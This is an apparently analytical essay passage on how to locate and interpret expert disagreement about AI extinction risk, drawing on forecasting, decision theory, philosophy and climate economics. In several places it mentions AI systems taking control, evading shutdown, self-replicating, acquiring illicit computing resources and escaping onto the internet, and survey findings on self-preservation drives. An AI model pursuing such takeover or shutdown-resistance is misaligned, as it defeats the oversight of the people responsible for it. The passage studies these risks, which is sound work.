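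Their scores would still be almost identical, because they differ on only 1% of events and the penalty there is small. If ε is G's minimum, F's average advantage is of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Luck has a much larger effect, so to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead, an examiner would need on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score. When ε is 1%, that is a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

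These figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Simply counting how many events happen can require even fewer. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, G's figure is probably too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none if 1% were right.

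An examiner can therefore catch someone who exaggerates small risks by asking about many of them. But she can't show that skill at estimating the risk of floods or bank failures carries over to AI extinction. The case depends mostly on this missing reference class, and the thought experiment adds less to it than it seems to.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to work on it. And because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out something that then happens, Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an uncertain forecaster has reason to report the upper end of her range. This second argument is weaker. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 10%, she maximizes her expected score by saying 5%, which is also the right figure to use when deciding whether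 to buy insurance.

They conclude that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as by restricting openly released AI models. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity. One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to the essay's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

Forecasters who defend giving numbers answer that people who refuse to give one still have an estimate. They express it in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Defenders also value the record of how estimates change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics,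 so this example is weak evidence about forecasts of AI extinction.

A better reason to ask for numbers is that they can expose a contradiction, as they did with the two versions of Carlsmith's argument. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million can't consistently give a 1% chance to a cyberattack that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand, because that possibility alone contributes one in 100,000. At least one of her numbers must be wrong, and we can tell this without a reference class.

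Even inaccurate numbers can also show where people disagree. In the three-step example, A's 0.5 and B's 0.003 might both be useless guides to whether people will lose control of AI. They would still show that A and B disagree about step 3, if each number reflects what that person thinks. But people may not have a settled opinion to report, as the concerned group's shifting answers in the adversarial collaboration suggest. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question again a month later in different words.

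The objection applies again when somebody acts on the result. A ministry that funds research on step 3 because the gap is there is using the numbers in public policy. But funding a study doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts need less justification when the stakes are lower. They also favour forecasts of AI milestones with clearly defined outcomes. Step 1 is close to such a milestone, but step 3 has no precedent. The objection would apply in full to a government that restricted AI development because of A's 0.5.

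### Belief, Plausibility and probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but know nothing about the other three.

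| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (*Belief*) | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| How far does the evidence leave a star possible? (*Plausibility*) | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly don't |
| How likely is a star? (*probability*) | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |

An expert's view of AI catastrophe can also be written as three numbers that add up to 1: C, her certainty that catastrophe will happen; N, her certainty that it won't; and I, her ignorance. For the die, the numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), so two very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability.

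| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

The first expert thinks she knows everything relevant, while the second thinks he knows almost nothing. They also have different reasons to support research. A study that added 0.002 to the evidence for catastrophe would raise the second expert's probability from 25% to 50% but barely change the first expert's.

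Part of a disagreement can therefore be about wording. Suppose two people both hold the second view, and someone asks them about the risk. One gives the strength of the evidence, 0.1%, and the other gives the probability, 25%. The two people agree, but their answers differ by a factor of 250, as the two groups' medians did at the start of the adversarial collaboration.

There is little sign that this happened in that study, where the participants talked for weeks and gave different reasons for their views. Lohn takes the concerned group's appeal to past extinctions as a sign of a high C, and the sceptics' observation that the world changes slowly as a sign of a high N. He also shows that the groups' medians are mathematically compatible with equal Belief in catastrophe, in which case the groups would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Finding out whether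 this is so would take only two more questions, about how strong the evidence is on each side. Lohn had not seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk before.

The formula for probability leaves out ignorance, which is a serious weakness. If you had seen only one side of the die, and it had a star, your view would be [1/6, 0, 5/6] and the formula would make a star 100% likely. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give a more sensible 58%. But by that rule, the second expert's probability of catastrophe is 49.9%, so the two experts no longer agree. Whether their probabilities match depends on a rule for handling ignorance that perhaps neither of them has considered.

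Combining experts' estimates raises a similar problem. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and asks how to treat the remaining 85% and 80%. If the remainder is all certainty that catastrophe *won't* happen, the conflict between the experts is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest. An analyst might also treat each expert as only 30% reliable and count the other 70% as ignorance.

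| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, with experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The same two statements can produce a combined Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining statements can give strange and conflicting results, and that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable". A high Plausibility alone is a poor reason to act, because anything nobody has investigated, such as an alien landing, is highly plausible in this sense. The three numbers are more useful for finding out what an expert meant than for deciding what to do.

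Asking for Belief and Plausibility also leaves some ambiguities, such as how much future safety work each forecaster assumes. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that estimates of asteroid risk ignore any attempt to divert the asteroid. If they included such attempts, our confidence in diverting asteroids would make the risk look negligible and the effort unnecessary. AI risk has no equally clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. One forecaster may assume a great deal of safety work and another very little.

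### How the model is divided

Even if A and B report their opinions perfectly, where they disagree depends on how the risk is divided into steps. When step 3 of the three-step example was split into an attempt to take control and the success of that attempt, slightly more of the gap fell in the attempt. Another modeller might instead ask whether people lose control for a time, perhaps through a malfunction, and whether they then fail to regain it.

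| Part of step 3 | A | B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First division* | | | |
| AI systems try to take control | 1 | 0.06 | 55% |
| They succeed permanently | 0.5 | 0.05 | 45% |
| *Second division* | | | |
| People lose control for a time | 0.8 | 0.1 | 41% |
| They never regain it | 0.625 | 0.03 | 59% |

Both divisions give 0.5 for A and 0.003 for B, and neither model contains a mistake. A funder who saw only the first division might pay for research on AI systems' goals, while one who saw only the second might pay for research on recovering from failures.

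Apparent agreement can also depend on how the model is divided into steps. A and B both put step 2 at 0.5. Suppose A is certain that training will give some systems unintended goals but thinks the goals have only an even chance of surviving attempts to correct them, while B thinks such goals have an even chance of arising and is certain they would survive. A and B then disagree by a factor of two about each part, in opposite directions, but the original model shows no disagreement.

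In these examples, the totals stay the same however the modeller divides the steps, but real people's totals may change. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. They found that people were quite insensitive to what the diagram left out, and thought a cause more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

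*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) also reports that when researchers removed branches, people didn't transfer all of their probability to the branch for "all other" causes. It identifies availability as a broad threat to such judgements, meaning that people underrate causes that don't easily come to mind. People may be even worse at noticing what is missing from a model of AI catastrophe, which is less familiar than a car that won't start.

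### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking an event into many steps may also make it look less likely than it is. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

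Yudkowsky blames three habits for such results. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make the total arbitrarily small by adding stages. For example, ten stages at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

A simple model shows how large an error the first habit can cause. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the contest starts, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these together gives 1.6%. The true chance of passing all six is 27%, because a strong candidate would probably pass them all. Once the candidate has passed four, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 81%.

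Multiplication is still valid if each probability takes the earlier stages into account. Jeff Kaufman made this point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), discussing Yudkowsky's other example, which was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that freezing his body would lead to his revival. He had made his probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, and he saw no other route that was likely enough to matter. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, but thought that breaking a problem into steps usually improves an estimate. Businesses do this successfully when they predict how many visitors will become customers, but they can check their predictions against sales, which gives them a large advantage over anyone forecasting an AI catastrophe.

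Neither side has much evidence about how often the method fails. Yudkowsky offers two examples, and Kaufman ended by asking readers for more.

A hidden common cause can also mislead people about where they disagree, even if they condition correctly. Suppose C and D agree that each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy to control. They disagree only about how likely AI is to be hard to control, which C puts at 90% and D at 10%.

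| | C | D | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 69% |
| Step 2, given step 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 26% |
| Step 3, given steps 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 4% |
| Total | 66% | 7.4% | |

Most of the gap appears in step 1 only because that step comes first. If step 1 happens, D concludes that AI is probably harder to control than she had thought, so her later answers move towards C's. If the steps were in another order, the 69% would go to whichever came first. A better model would include the difficulty of controlling AI as a separate question, and the whole disagreement would appear there.

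Overlooking some routes to catastrophe causes a different error. The three-step example covers only catastrophes in which AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, so it omits, for instance, those that a person deliberately uses AI to cause. If A and B each added one percentage point for the omitted routes, their totals would become 21% and 1.12%. The ratio between them would fall from 167 to 19, even though their estimates for the original three steps stayed the same.

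*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite problem, in which adding routes to catastrophe can mislead. Someone who lists ten independent routes and feels unable to go below 5% for any of them will get a total risk of about 40%, even if most of the routes are far-fetched. A sceptic and a worried person could each choose the form of argument that suits them, and every number in both arguments might look moderate.

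### Whether there is a correct number to find

Better modelling might not lead everyone to the same probability. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) defines a probability as *canonical* if it stays about the same across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The post argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe is non-canonical, unlike the risk of a large asteroid impact, where observations of orbits push everyone towards a similar figure.

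Its main argument uses Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the first ÷ probability of the evidence under the second)

If a worried framework and an optimistic one both predict that AI will improve for years without disaster, each uneventful year is about equally likely under both, so the fraction in brackets is close to 1 and the odds hardly move. Other evidence may move people who hold the two frameworks in opposite directions, as participants in the adversarial collaboration split over very fast economic growth.

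The post also raises the problem that existential catastrophe is hard to define in a testable way. Some people define it as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite period of history can show that a loss is permanent, so any test observers could apply must misclassify some possible futures. The adversarial collaboration set a limit of a million years for a collapse, which makes the event definite but is arbitrary.

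The claim about evidence is too strong if it covers everything that could happen before a catastrophe. Yael and Blake, the collaboration's median pair, put the chance of finding that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown at 31.5% and 15%, respectively. Such a finding would roughly double the odds in favor of Yael's view over Blake's. An observer who started at 1,000 to 1 against Yael would need about ten independent findings of that strength to reach even odds, which is a lot of evidence but not impossible to get.

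*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes something close to naming cruxes, which is that people with rival frameworks agree in advance on which events must come before a catastrophe and whether each would raise or lower the risk. One suggested event is an AI acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. Agreeing on the direction isn't enough to make two people converge, though, since the finding about replication would worry both Yael and Blake but still widen the gap between them.

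### Ranges, rankings and rival models

People can state their assumptions openly without giving exact figures. Suppose A puts the probability of step 3 between 0.2 and 0.8, and B puts it between 0.0003 and 0.03. The ranges don't overlap, so A and B disagree about step 3 whichever figures within them are best. If B's range went up to 0.3, they might not disagree, and a table of single numbers wouldn't show this.

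Ranges quickly become too wide to be useful when people multiply them. If each of six steps could vary by a factor of ten, the product could vary by a factor of a million. The ends of a range are also guesses, and somebody who can't justify an estimate of 0.003 may be no better able to justify 0.0003 as its lower bound.

*Sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the inputs to see how the result changes, shows which conclusions hold despite the imprecision. In the version of the three-step example where B's numbers were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.03, step 3 accounted for 55% of the gap. If B's third number could be anything from 0.01 to 0.1, step 3's share would range from 63% down to 41%. The 55% was falsely precise, but step 3 is still the largest source of disagreement, or at worst tied with step 2.

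The steps rank in the same order when their shares are measured another way. A *Shapley value* is the average effect of changing one input, taken over every order in which all the inputs could be changed. Using Shapley values in percentage points, steps 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 19%, 35% and 46%, compared with 14%, 31% and 55% using logarithms. The difference doesn't matter to someone who needs to know only which step to study first.

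Rankings still depend on the decomposition, because the two ways of dividing step 3 put different kinds of question at the top. The only way to discover this is to try more than one decomposition. If several models rank the same question at the top, a funder has better reason to study it. Otherwise, the parties can ask which structural choice caused the difference.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, recommend using several models for similar reasons. They note that two models could give very different figures for annual damage and still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful. The paper, which Lohn co-wrote, grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. It deals mainly with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and covers only part of the risk of losing control of AI.

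Climate scientists and weather forecasters also combine models, and weight each one by how well it has predicted past events. Nobody can calculate such weights for AI catastrophes, because none has occurred. Models built by people with similar views may leave out the same things, so their agreement could come from a shared mistake.

Jackson and colleagues describe several other unsolved problems. Practitioners disagree about which type of model suits which risk. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, since five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten inputs have 45. Most models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

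How detailed a model should be is also an open question. Finer models can represent more of what matters, but with sparse data they may give "a false sense of accuracy" and be very sensitive to poorly supported assumptions. Models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many of their totals are better read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help compare safeguards, but a regulator can't use it to certify that an AI system is safe.

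Sensitivity tests and stable rankings show that a model is consistent, but not that it's right. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking models one part at a time. For example, researchers can measure in an experiment how much an AI system helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the figure in the model. They have no comparable experiment for whether people would permanently lose control of AI, which is where A and B disagree.

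## The objection that the disagreement cannot be reduced to parameters

A and B can read the same papers, accept all the facts in them, and still put different numbers on step 3 of the three-step example. They may trust theoretical arguments to different degrees, want different standards of proof before anyone acts, care about different things, or have started with different expectations. According to this objection, expressing these differences as a parameter gives them a technical name without explaining them, and makes a dispute that no measurement could settle look like a shortage of data.

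Bayes' rule shows how two people can respond to evidence in exactly the same way and still disagree. Suppose A starts with odds of 1 to 10 that people will permanently lose control of AI, and B starts with odds of 3 to 10,000. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if people will lose control as if they won't. A's odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5, and B's rise to 3 to 1,000, or about 0.003. The whole gap comes from their starting odds, which the model does not include.

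More evidence could close this gap. Four more findings of the same strength would take A above 99.9% and B to about 97%. But researchers would have to get those findings before a catastrophe, and both people would have to accept them. B may believe that a clever person can build a persuasive theoretical argument for almost anything. B would then think an argument for catastrophe is about equally likely to exist whether or not its conclusion is true, so B's odds would stay about the same however many arguments A produced. The sceptical forecasters' reluctance to trust arguments with several steps may have had the same effect.

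People can also agree on the probability and disagree about what to do. One person may think a 5% risk justifies restricting AI companies, while another thinks governments should restrict only what someone has shown to be harmful. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a similar split between "Ethics" researchers, who work on harms such as bias, and "Alignment" researchers, who worry about AI that nobody can control. They disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Independently of that, Alignment's research agenda is mainly utilitarian and includes the interests of future generations, while Ethics gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

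Even if the two camps agreed on the probability, they could still want to spend the same money differently. Bristow and colleagues stress that both descriptions of the camps are stereotypes, and that the camps overlap and support many of the same policies.

### Deep disagreement

The philosophical version of the objection comes from Fogelin's *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). Fogelin thought that ordinary argument depends on shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. In a *deep disagreement*, the parties lack these because their fundamental principles clash. Opponents on abortion, for example, may accept the same biology and much of the same morality but differ over the moral status of a fetus. Anger and stubbornness don't make a disagreement deep, since a stubborn person may share all the premises needed to settle the question.

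Fogelin concluded that deep disagreements "undercut the conditions essential to arguing" and that people can't resolve them rationally. The philosopher Larry Wright separates the modest claim that giving reasons can't settle some disputes from the radical claim that no rational means can. Eight weeks of discussion among AI forecasters fit the modest claim fairly well, but they are not evidence for the radical one, because events might still settle a dispute that argument could not.

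Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replied that there was no cause for alarm. People who lack common ground can often create it as they argue, by looking for cases they judge alike and working outwards. The METR question is a small example, since Blake and Yael helped to find an event that both thought relevant, though they disagreed about almost everything it implied.

In another reply, *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman (2005) argued that deep disagreements can have a rational resolution, which may be for both sides to suspend judgement. Henderson (2020) objects that this resolution is superficial and that Fogelin had something more substantial in mind. Such a resolution is also not much help to a regulator, who has to allow or forbid an AI system even when the experts suspend judgement.

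A model can handle some deep disagreements better than others. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two ideas of deep disagreement in Fogelin's paper, a clash over ultimate beliefs and a clash between whole systems of belief. A modeller could represent a clash over one ultimate belief, such as how much future people matter, as a single weight. If whole systems of belief clash, many parameters will differ together, and a table of each parameter's share of the gap will make one disagreement look like many separate ones.

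### When more science feeds the dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research can strengthen both sides of a dispute about values. A complicated problem involves many facts, and each discipline studies different ones. Ecologists study unpredictable interactions between living things and tend to find reasons for caution about genetically modified crops, while molecular biologists study how to control a plant's traits and tend to find reasons for confidence. Further research therefore gives both sides more good science to cite.

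Sarewitz didn't think either group was distorting its results. He argued that the public debates the science instead of the values, and that politicians can put off a choice by asking for more studies. He wanted people to argue openly about their goals and settle them through politics first. Scientists could then help them reach those goals.

Roger Pielke Jr. in effect replies in *The Honest Broker* (2007), where he distinguishes two kinds of politics. If a tornado is coming, everyone in the building wants to survive, so information about its path may be enough to settle what to do. But information about fetal development won't settle a dispute about abortion in the same way. Sarewitz's argument is strong for disputes like the one about abortion but weak for cases like the tornado, so it doesn't show that research on a named crux is always futile.

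Disagreement about AI risk is partly about facts and partly about values. Almost nobody in the debate wants humanity to die out, but people differ over how much growth, freedom or medical progress they would give up to reduce the risk. The pattern Sarewitz describes, in which research gives each side something to cite, doesn't prove that values are to blame. Whitfill and Wu's two models of AI research also gave each side something to cite, on the factual question of how well labour can replace computing power.

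### Disputes about words

Some disagreements that look deep are only about a word. To test for this, David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes that the parties stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they can't, and the word doesn't stand for something too basic to put in other terms, their dispute was verbal. In William James's example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side. People who argue about whether the man goes "round" the squirrel usually agree about where both of them went.

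In the three-step example, A might count a voluntary handover of power to AI as a loss of control while B doesn't. They could stop using the phrase "loss of control" and give separate probabilities for two outcomes that can't both happen.

| Outcome, given steps 1 and 2 | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take control by force or deception | 0.1 | 0.003 | 33 |
| People give up control voluntarily and for good | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
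| Either | 0.5 | 0.403 | 1.2 |

The original ratio of 167 compared A's answer about both outcomes with B's answer about one. On a logarithmic scale, about 69% of the gap remains if they both use B's meaning, but only 4% remains if they both use A's. How much of the dispute is verbal therefore depends on whose meaning they use, but the table shows exactly what A and B disagree about.

Chalmers recognises that the test can fail when people reach a concept so basic that they can't put it in other terms, and "ought" may be one. If A and B disagree about whether people *ought* to hand over control, banning the word might leave them unable to state a real disagreement. A dispute about a word can also matter in practice when a law or treaty uses it, because somebody has to decide which cases it covers.

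### What podcast guests disagree about

The best evidence on how much of the AI dispute is about values comes from Koçak and colleagues, whose five kinds of disagreement appeared in the first section. They studied 493 podcast episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

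For each pair of optimistic and pessimistic arguments, the models checked whether both conclusions could be true. If not, they searched for premises that made incompatible claims about the same thing and labelled each conflict. They then separated the conflicts that would disappear if another were settled from those that would not, called *roots*. The table gives the average results for existential risk.

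| Kind | Share of all premises | Share of disagreements | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 29% | 37% | 40% |
| Forecasting | 11% | 25% | 26% |
| Factual | 39% | 19% | 19% |
| Evaluative | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Definitional | 5% | 3% | 4% |

Forecasts made up a much larger share of the disagreements than of the premises, and claims about present facts made up a much smaller share. Values made up about the same share of both, but a smaller share of the root disagreements, which suggests that many value disagreements depended on other disagreements.

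People might leave their values unsaid. Koçak and colleagues answer that the models also reconstructed unstated premises, including 42.5% of the evaluative ones, and that months of exchange in the adversarial collaboration didn't reveal a moral conflict either. The collaboration is weaker evidence than it seems, because its participants were forecasting whether a catastrophe would happen and had little reason to argue about values. Values would have mattered more if they had been deciding what to do about the risk.

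The method can find value disputes where they exist. In arguments about AI companions, 33% of the disagreements were evaluative. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes a chatbot companion, said 80% of conversations with it made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disputed none of her figures, but he preferred real human contact. The models classed all three disagreements between them as evaluative. This is some reason to believe the lower figure for existential risk, though the companion debate had only 65 conclusions.

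It is less clear how far the models can be trusted. They agreed fairly well on whether two arguments conflicted: all three gave the same answer for 86% of pairs. DeepSeek and Claude both found a given conflict 74% of the time and placed it in exactly the same premises 60% of the time. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its kind 85% of the time. Agreement between models also can't reveal an error they share. Koçak and colleagues report that in a 2023 test on written descriptions of conflicts, language models did nearly as well as people but attributed the conflicts to causal beliefs too often. Such a bias would produce a causal result, although newer models may not have it.

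The results have also changed with the method. An earlier version of the study covered fewer arguments on existential risk and allowed only one root per pair. Moral disagreements made up 1% of roots in that version and 11% in the current one, while definitional disagreements fell from 17% to 4%. The earlier version traced the dispute between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy to whether anyone can control advanced AI at all, while the current one traces it mostly to the pace of progress. Causal questions and forecasts were the most common roots in both versions, so that finding is more reliable than any exact percentage or the diagnosis of any single dispute.

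The scheme has no category for disputes about standards of evidence, which are central to the objection. The investor Marc Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk are untestable speculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, describes how an AI might find security flaws, escape onto the internet and improve itself unobserved. The models labelled one root of their disagreement "factual" (whether such arguments have testable content) and the other "causal" (whether the arguments contradict themselves). Koçak and colleagues comment that this is partly a dispute about what kind of claim counts as evidence. Some of the 19% and the 37% may therefore be disagreements that no experiment would settle.

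Research may also be unable to settle a causal question for other reasons. In the earlier version, the researchers sorted 518 causal disagreements into 63 questions. They judged that experiments or simulations could directly address a few of these, such as what regulation would achieve. For many others, including whether people can keep control of AI, they thought research could only narrow the possibilities. They saw some as basic differences in how people see the world, such as whether the danger lies in AI itself or in the people who use it. The 40% figure for causal roots is therefore an upper limit on what research into causes could resolve, and the true figure is probably lower.

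### Tools and agents

A survey can show which beliefs go together. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. The survey defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and some of the average ratings are below.

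| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

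Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that the risks were overstated, that AIs would have no goals of their own, and that people could switch them off. Those who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* expected AIs to have self-preservation drives and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Views on how serious the risk is also correlated with when people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

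These clusters partly support the objection, since they look more like two overall views of AI than a dispute about one number. But people who think an off switch will work have good reason to want AGI sooner, so the correlation doesn't show that preferences cause beliefs. The table also contains a plausible crux, because safety researchers and academics differ little over whether self-preservation drives will emerge but a great deal over whether people can turn the systems off. B gave much the same reason for a low number in step 3. The evidence is weak, because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

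Field thinks some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Most respondents (63%) had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as survival. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People may also read about safety because they are already worried.

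A small experiment in the survey gives little evidence that information would close the gap. Each participant read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that reading had an effect. Only 87 people reached the experiment, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether someone's view can change.

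The survey also shows that people can disagree about the size of a risk without disagreeing about what to do. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both.

### The discount rate in climate economics

Economists have had a dispute in which a single parameter combined facts with ethics. In 2006, Nicholas Stern concluded in a review for the British government that unchecked climate change would do damage equivalent to losing at least 5% of world output every year, while avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%. He called for strong, immediate action. William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard models of climate economics, recommended starting with modest carbon prices and raising them over time.

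The disagreement came largely from the *discount rate*, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year that people have to wait for it. Both economists used a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ measures how much less people's welfare counts merely because it comes later. The table rounds the two economists' values.

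| | Stern | Nordhaus | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% | 34% |
| η | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| g | 1.3% | 2% | 26% |
| Discount rate r | 1.4% | 5.5% | |
| Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion | |

The two present values differ by a factor of 53. Because η and g multiply each other, the table averages their effects over the possible orders of changing them.

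Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review*, tested the diagnosis by putting Stern's values of δ and η into his own model. With nothing else changed, the best carbon price for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon. He then kept Stern's δ but raised η to about 3, so that the model matched the returns investors actually earn, and the price fell to about $36. Someone could therefore give future people nearly equal weight without accepting Stern's conclusion. The crux was the discount rate that δ and η together produce, and whether that rate had to match market returns.

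Forecasters can estimate growth, but the choice of δ is almost entirely ethical. Stern saw no reason to discount the welfare of later generations except that they might never exist, and his 0.1% a year implies roughly a 10% chance of extinction within a century. The choice of η is partly ethical, because it sets how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one, but economists can also estimate it from people's behaviour. Nordhaus thought modellers should infer both values from market returns, not from their own moral views. He and Stern chose different numbers because they disagreed about what counts as evidence for a discount rate.

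So the critics are right that the parameters recorded a disagreement that measurement couldn't settle. Even so, writing them down let people criticise the ethics. The economist Partha Dasgupta worked out how much a society should save if it applied Stern's values consistently. In a simple model,

share of output saved = (return − δ) / (η × return)

With a return of 4%, Stern's values imply saving 97.5% of output, which hardly anyone would accept. Raising η to 3 lowers the figure to 32.5%. Brad DeLong, another economist, replied that the model leaves out technological progress, and that including it would make the figure much lower. The calculation and the reply each gave people a reason to reconsider a value, although neither measured one. Argument can therefore change a disagreement about values even when data doesn't.

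Robert Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that climate-economy models convey "a level of knowledge and precision that is simply illusory". The modeller can get almost any answer by choosing the discount rate. The equations that turn warming into economic losses have almost no basis in theory or data, particularly for extreme warming, and the models reveal little about catastrophes. Locating the dispute in the discount rate may have made the damage equations look more settled than they were, because Stern and Nordhaus weren't arguing about them. Similarly, if A and B both put 0.5 on step 2, their agreement is no evidence that 0.5 is right.

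Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, asked more than 200 experts about the discount rate and its components. The experts' preferred rates ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than three-quarters would accept 2%, and over 90% would accept a rate between 1% and 3%. Most of their answers didn't fit Ramsey's formula, so most of these experts hadn't arrived at a rate through the parameters in the famous dispute. They could agree on an acceptable rate without agreeing on its components, though someone looking only at the components would expect them to disagree on the rate too.

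That agreement has limits. Damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $370 billion today at 1% and $52 billion at 3%, so the two values still differ by a factor of seven. The survey was about a rate for safe investments, whereas Nordhaus's rate reflected the return on ordinary capital, which includes a reward for risk. "Acceptable" is also a weaker standard than "correct", though it may be the one that matters when people have to choose one number together.

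### Bargaining, voting and hedging

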